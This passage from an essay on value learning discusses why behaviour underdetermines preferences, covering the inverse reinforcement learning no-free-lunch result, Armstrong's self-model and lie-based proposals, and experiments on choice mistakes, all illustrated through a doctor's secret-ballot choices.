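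Reversing everything also costs almost nothing. Write −R for the reward function with all its scores reversed, and −p for the planner that treats every reward function as if it were reversed, so that (−p)(R) = p(−R). Then

(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π.

The doctor may love modesty and pursue it fairly well, but her behaviour is equally consistent with hating modesty and being remarkably bad at avoiding it. Although nobody would believe the second description, it is almost as simple as the first.

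Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that any sensible account of a person is more complicated than the useless ones, because it has to include the exact size of each of her biases. For example, it would have to include the fact that an arbitrary number influences what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. All the results about simplicity assume a reasonable programming language, and nobody has managed to define "reasonable". The reversal would remain a problem even if the sensible account turned out to be simple.

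Knowing roughly how someone plans may still not be enough to infer their preferences. In *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, Skalse and Abate (2024) studied agents whose discounting of the future makes them inconsistent over time, like a person who plans an effort and then avoids it. They found that such an agent's behaviour generally reveals too little about its preferences to determine what it would be best off doing. People who are still learning pose a further problem, because their early choices may be poor attempts to get what they want. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) proved that an observer can infer a learner's preferences under some assumptions about how the learner improves, but that no such guarantee is possible under others.

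### Assumptions about how people err

Every day, people nevertheless work out what their friends want, and they often agree with one another about it. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions that do not come from behaviour alone. They call these assumptions normative because they concern what people are likely to value and what counts as a reasonable way to pursue it.

Economists rely on such assumptions too. Credit card holders with new accounts pay about four times as much in fees as experienced ones, and someone who has just paid a late fee is a third less likely to pay one the following month. Beshears and colleagues conclude that the early fees were mistakes and that the later behaviour shows what people want. This is surely right, but it depends on the assumption that experience makes people better at getting what they want without changing what they want.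 That assumption is safe for late fees, but less safe for a doctor who has spent twenty years among people who admire titles and may have come to admire them too.

Plato's Glaucon and Adam Smith disagreed largely about an assumption of this kind. Glaucon assumed that people show what they value once nobody can see them. If he is right, the secret ballot counts against weak modesty. Smith thought that people judge worse when alone, in which case weak modesty is what we would expect. More secret ballots from the doctor would not settle which of them is right.

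Observers might learn more from how a person reaches a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker with Bob. Only one unlikely pair of cards could beat her hand, but Bob is betting as though he has it. Alice stays in. She may want to win the money and have calculated that Bob's cards are probably worse. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing, and have judged from his confidence that he will win. If we could see that she worked out the odds from the cards and stayed in because the odds favoured her, we would know she wanted the money.

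This requires knowing what each step in her thinking means, which is much harder with a brain than with a labelled computer program. It would be easier to deal Alice another hand and let her see Bob's cards. But to learn from what she did next, we would have to assume that she can tell a winning hand from a losing one and isn't trying to do the opposite of what she wants.

### Poor liars and shared self-models

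One possible assumption is that people are right about their own values. Armstrong's essay *Beyond algorithmic equivalence* describes someone whose valuation of an object depends partly on a random number she has just seen. When she predicts how she will value the object later, she leaves the number out. If she learns that such numbers affect her, she arranges not to see them. Armstrong proposes that her values are the ones in her model of herself, and that the number's influence is a bias because she tries to block it.

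The doctor could similarly ask the department's secretary to leave the titled post off her ballot. That would be good but not conclusive evidence that she regards her secret choices as lapses. An ambitious doctor who stays quiet at meetings out of fear might make the same request for the same reason.

Another problem with defining values by a self-model is that nobody could have an unacknowledged standard, because a standard missing from the model would not count as a value. Much like reflective endorsement, the definition is a theory of which standards have authority for a person, and it leaves open whether something else is more persistent or guides more of her behaviour. Self-models also change. A reader of the essay gave the example of a philosopher who takes heroin and keeps changing his mind about whether it serves his values, though its effects on him stay the same.

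Armstrong thinks that people have similar self-models, and finds evidence for this in how badly they lie. In *Using lying to detect human values*, he asks why people grimace and hesitate when they claim values they don't hold, even though nobody could ever check. He answers that people interpret others with the same model they use for themselves, so their own values feel like facts to them, and lying about a value produces the same signs as lying about a fact. He suggests that an AI could learn to recognise lies about facts and then look for the same signs when people talk about their values.

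If he is right, the doctor's colleagues might have noticed something in her face when she said that prestige didn't matter to her. But people are poor at detecting lies even about facts, and someone may hesitate because she is nervous or has never considered the question. A reader of this essay raised a more basic objection. He had seen people claim values they plainly lacked, but most of them believed what they said and hadn't noticed the conduct that contradicted it. Because such people aren't lying, the method would miss their unacknowledged standards. At best, it detects standards that people knowingly conceal.

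Observers who share a model can share its errors, such as the tendency to assume that whatever they admire in a person belongs to the person's true self. The model is also less widely shared than Armstrong's suggestion requires. His paper with Mindermann cites research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and people disagreed about which choice was rational in a well-known puzzle about gambling. Some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. People even describe their own values differently when an interviewer changes the order of the questions.

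The doctor's account of herself is therefore useful evidence of what she would count as success or failure, but weaker evidence of why she ticked a particular box. It deserves more trust if she gives the same account in different settings and makes an effort to act on it, as the smokers did when they tried to quit.

### Showing people their own inconsistencies

Another approach is to show people the conflict and let them say which side was the mistake. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, tried this with simple principles of rational choice, such as that someone who chooses A over B and B over C should choose A over C. Participants could either have a principle applied to their choices or choose for themselves. About 85% chose to rely on any given principle, compared with about 10% for deliberately unappealing versions that said the opposite. When participants then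 chose between lotteries, those who had wanted to follow a principle broke it about as often as those who hadn't, much as the ethicists' stricter views made little difference to what they ate.

When participants saw that they had broken a principle they endorsed, they changed their lottery choices in 47% of cases and gave up the principle in 13%. In just over a third of cases, they left the conflict unresolved.

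The first figure suggests that many violations were mistakes by the participants' own standards. However, in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026) suspected that the unappealing principles had made the sensible ones look better. They removed the unappealing principles, displayed the lotteries so that people could see why they might want to break a principle, and let everyone revise their answers. Of the violations they could clearly classify, nearly 70% were intentional. In *Reconsidering mistakes*, Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026) reanalysed the original data, repeated part of the experiment with 451 people, and found that participants treated violations as mistakes for only two of the six principles.

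The result of a confrontation depends a good deal on how the experimenter stages it. If a colleague shows the doctor the minutes and the ballot paper and asks how she can reconcile them, she may change her choice because she thinks it was wrong or because she doesn't want to look inconsistent. A fairer test would let her decide in private whether to revise her choice, revise what she said about prestige, or leave both alone.

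### Comparing the tests

The three accounts of the doctor differ over which choice was a mistake. Her colleagues may also want to know which of the five structures she has: a concealed, overridden or unacknowledged standard, several context-bound standards, or an evaluation she constructs when asked. The table shows the result each structure should produce in five tests. It assumes that she says what she believes to be true when she is anonymous. Mental load means that she has something else to think about while she chooses, such as a long number to remember. A real cost might be giving up a month's pay to get the title.

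| Structure | Anonymity | Mental load | Time to reflect | Real cost | Confrontation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concealed | Takes the title and admits why | Her cover story slips | Improves the cover story | Pays for the title if she can pay secretly | Embarrassed but not surprised |
| Overridden | Little change if she is rested and thinks about it | Reaches for the title | Chooses as she professes | Thinks harder and declines to pay | Surprised, and corrects her choice |
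| Unacknowledged | Takes the title and denies that prestige mattered | Takes it with a worse excuse | Finds a better excuse | Pays, and says it is for something else | Argues or gets irritated |
| Context-bound | Follows the standard she uses alone | Little change within each setting | Follows the standard of the place where she reflects | Pays in one setting and not in the other | Sees no conflict |
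| Constructed | Shifts as she might with any new detail | Depends more on details such as the order of the boxes | Reaches a new judgment, perhaps a different one | Names a price that depends on the wording | Makes her answers consistent, then forgets |

Most single results don't settle which structure she has. If she takes the title anonymously, she could have any of the five, since even a doctor with an overridden standard may not bother to reflect when nobody is watching. If she takes it under mental load, an old standard may have returned, or she may have ticked the first box. Paying a month's salary for it would prove that she wants it badly, but people also pay a lot for things they don't judge themselves by, such as cigarettes. If she reflects and chooses the ward, she may have returned to her considered standard or put on a better performance for herself.

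Explanations alone don't settle what someone values either. In choice-blindness experiments, people can sincerely defend answers they never gave, so a doctor's fluent account of why she wanted the research budget doesn't show that she wanted it. A fake lie detector could help distinguish a standard she conceals from one she doesn't recognise in herself, because if she believed in the machine, she would admit only the standards she knew she held. List experiments could not place an individual doctor in the table, because they produce estimates only for groups.

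Combinations of tests are more useful. Her colleagues could observe her choices at two open meetings and on two secret ballots, holding one of each after a night shift and the other after a holiday. If she took the title only after night shifts, at both the meeting and the ballot, the best explanation would be an overridden standard. If she took it on both ballots and at neither meeting, tiredness would not explain her choices, and she would probably have a concealed standard, an unacknowledged one or several context-bound ones. An anonymous questionnaire could then narrow these down, since someone with an unacknowledged standard would deny that prestige had influenced her.

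The hardest case would be a doctor who admits on the questionnaire that she wanted the title for its prestige, but adds that she meant every word she said at the meeting. She might sincerely use two standards, or she might be hiding one and still protecting her reputation. Her colleagues could learn more by asking her at the next meeting, before anyone votes, whether she would mind if they saw her next secret ballot. If she sincerely judges herself by modesty while in the room, she may well expect to choose modestly later and see no reason to object. If she has been hiding her ambition, she has a good reason to object, though so does anyone who thinks secret ballots should stay secret.
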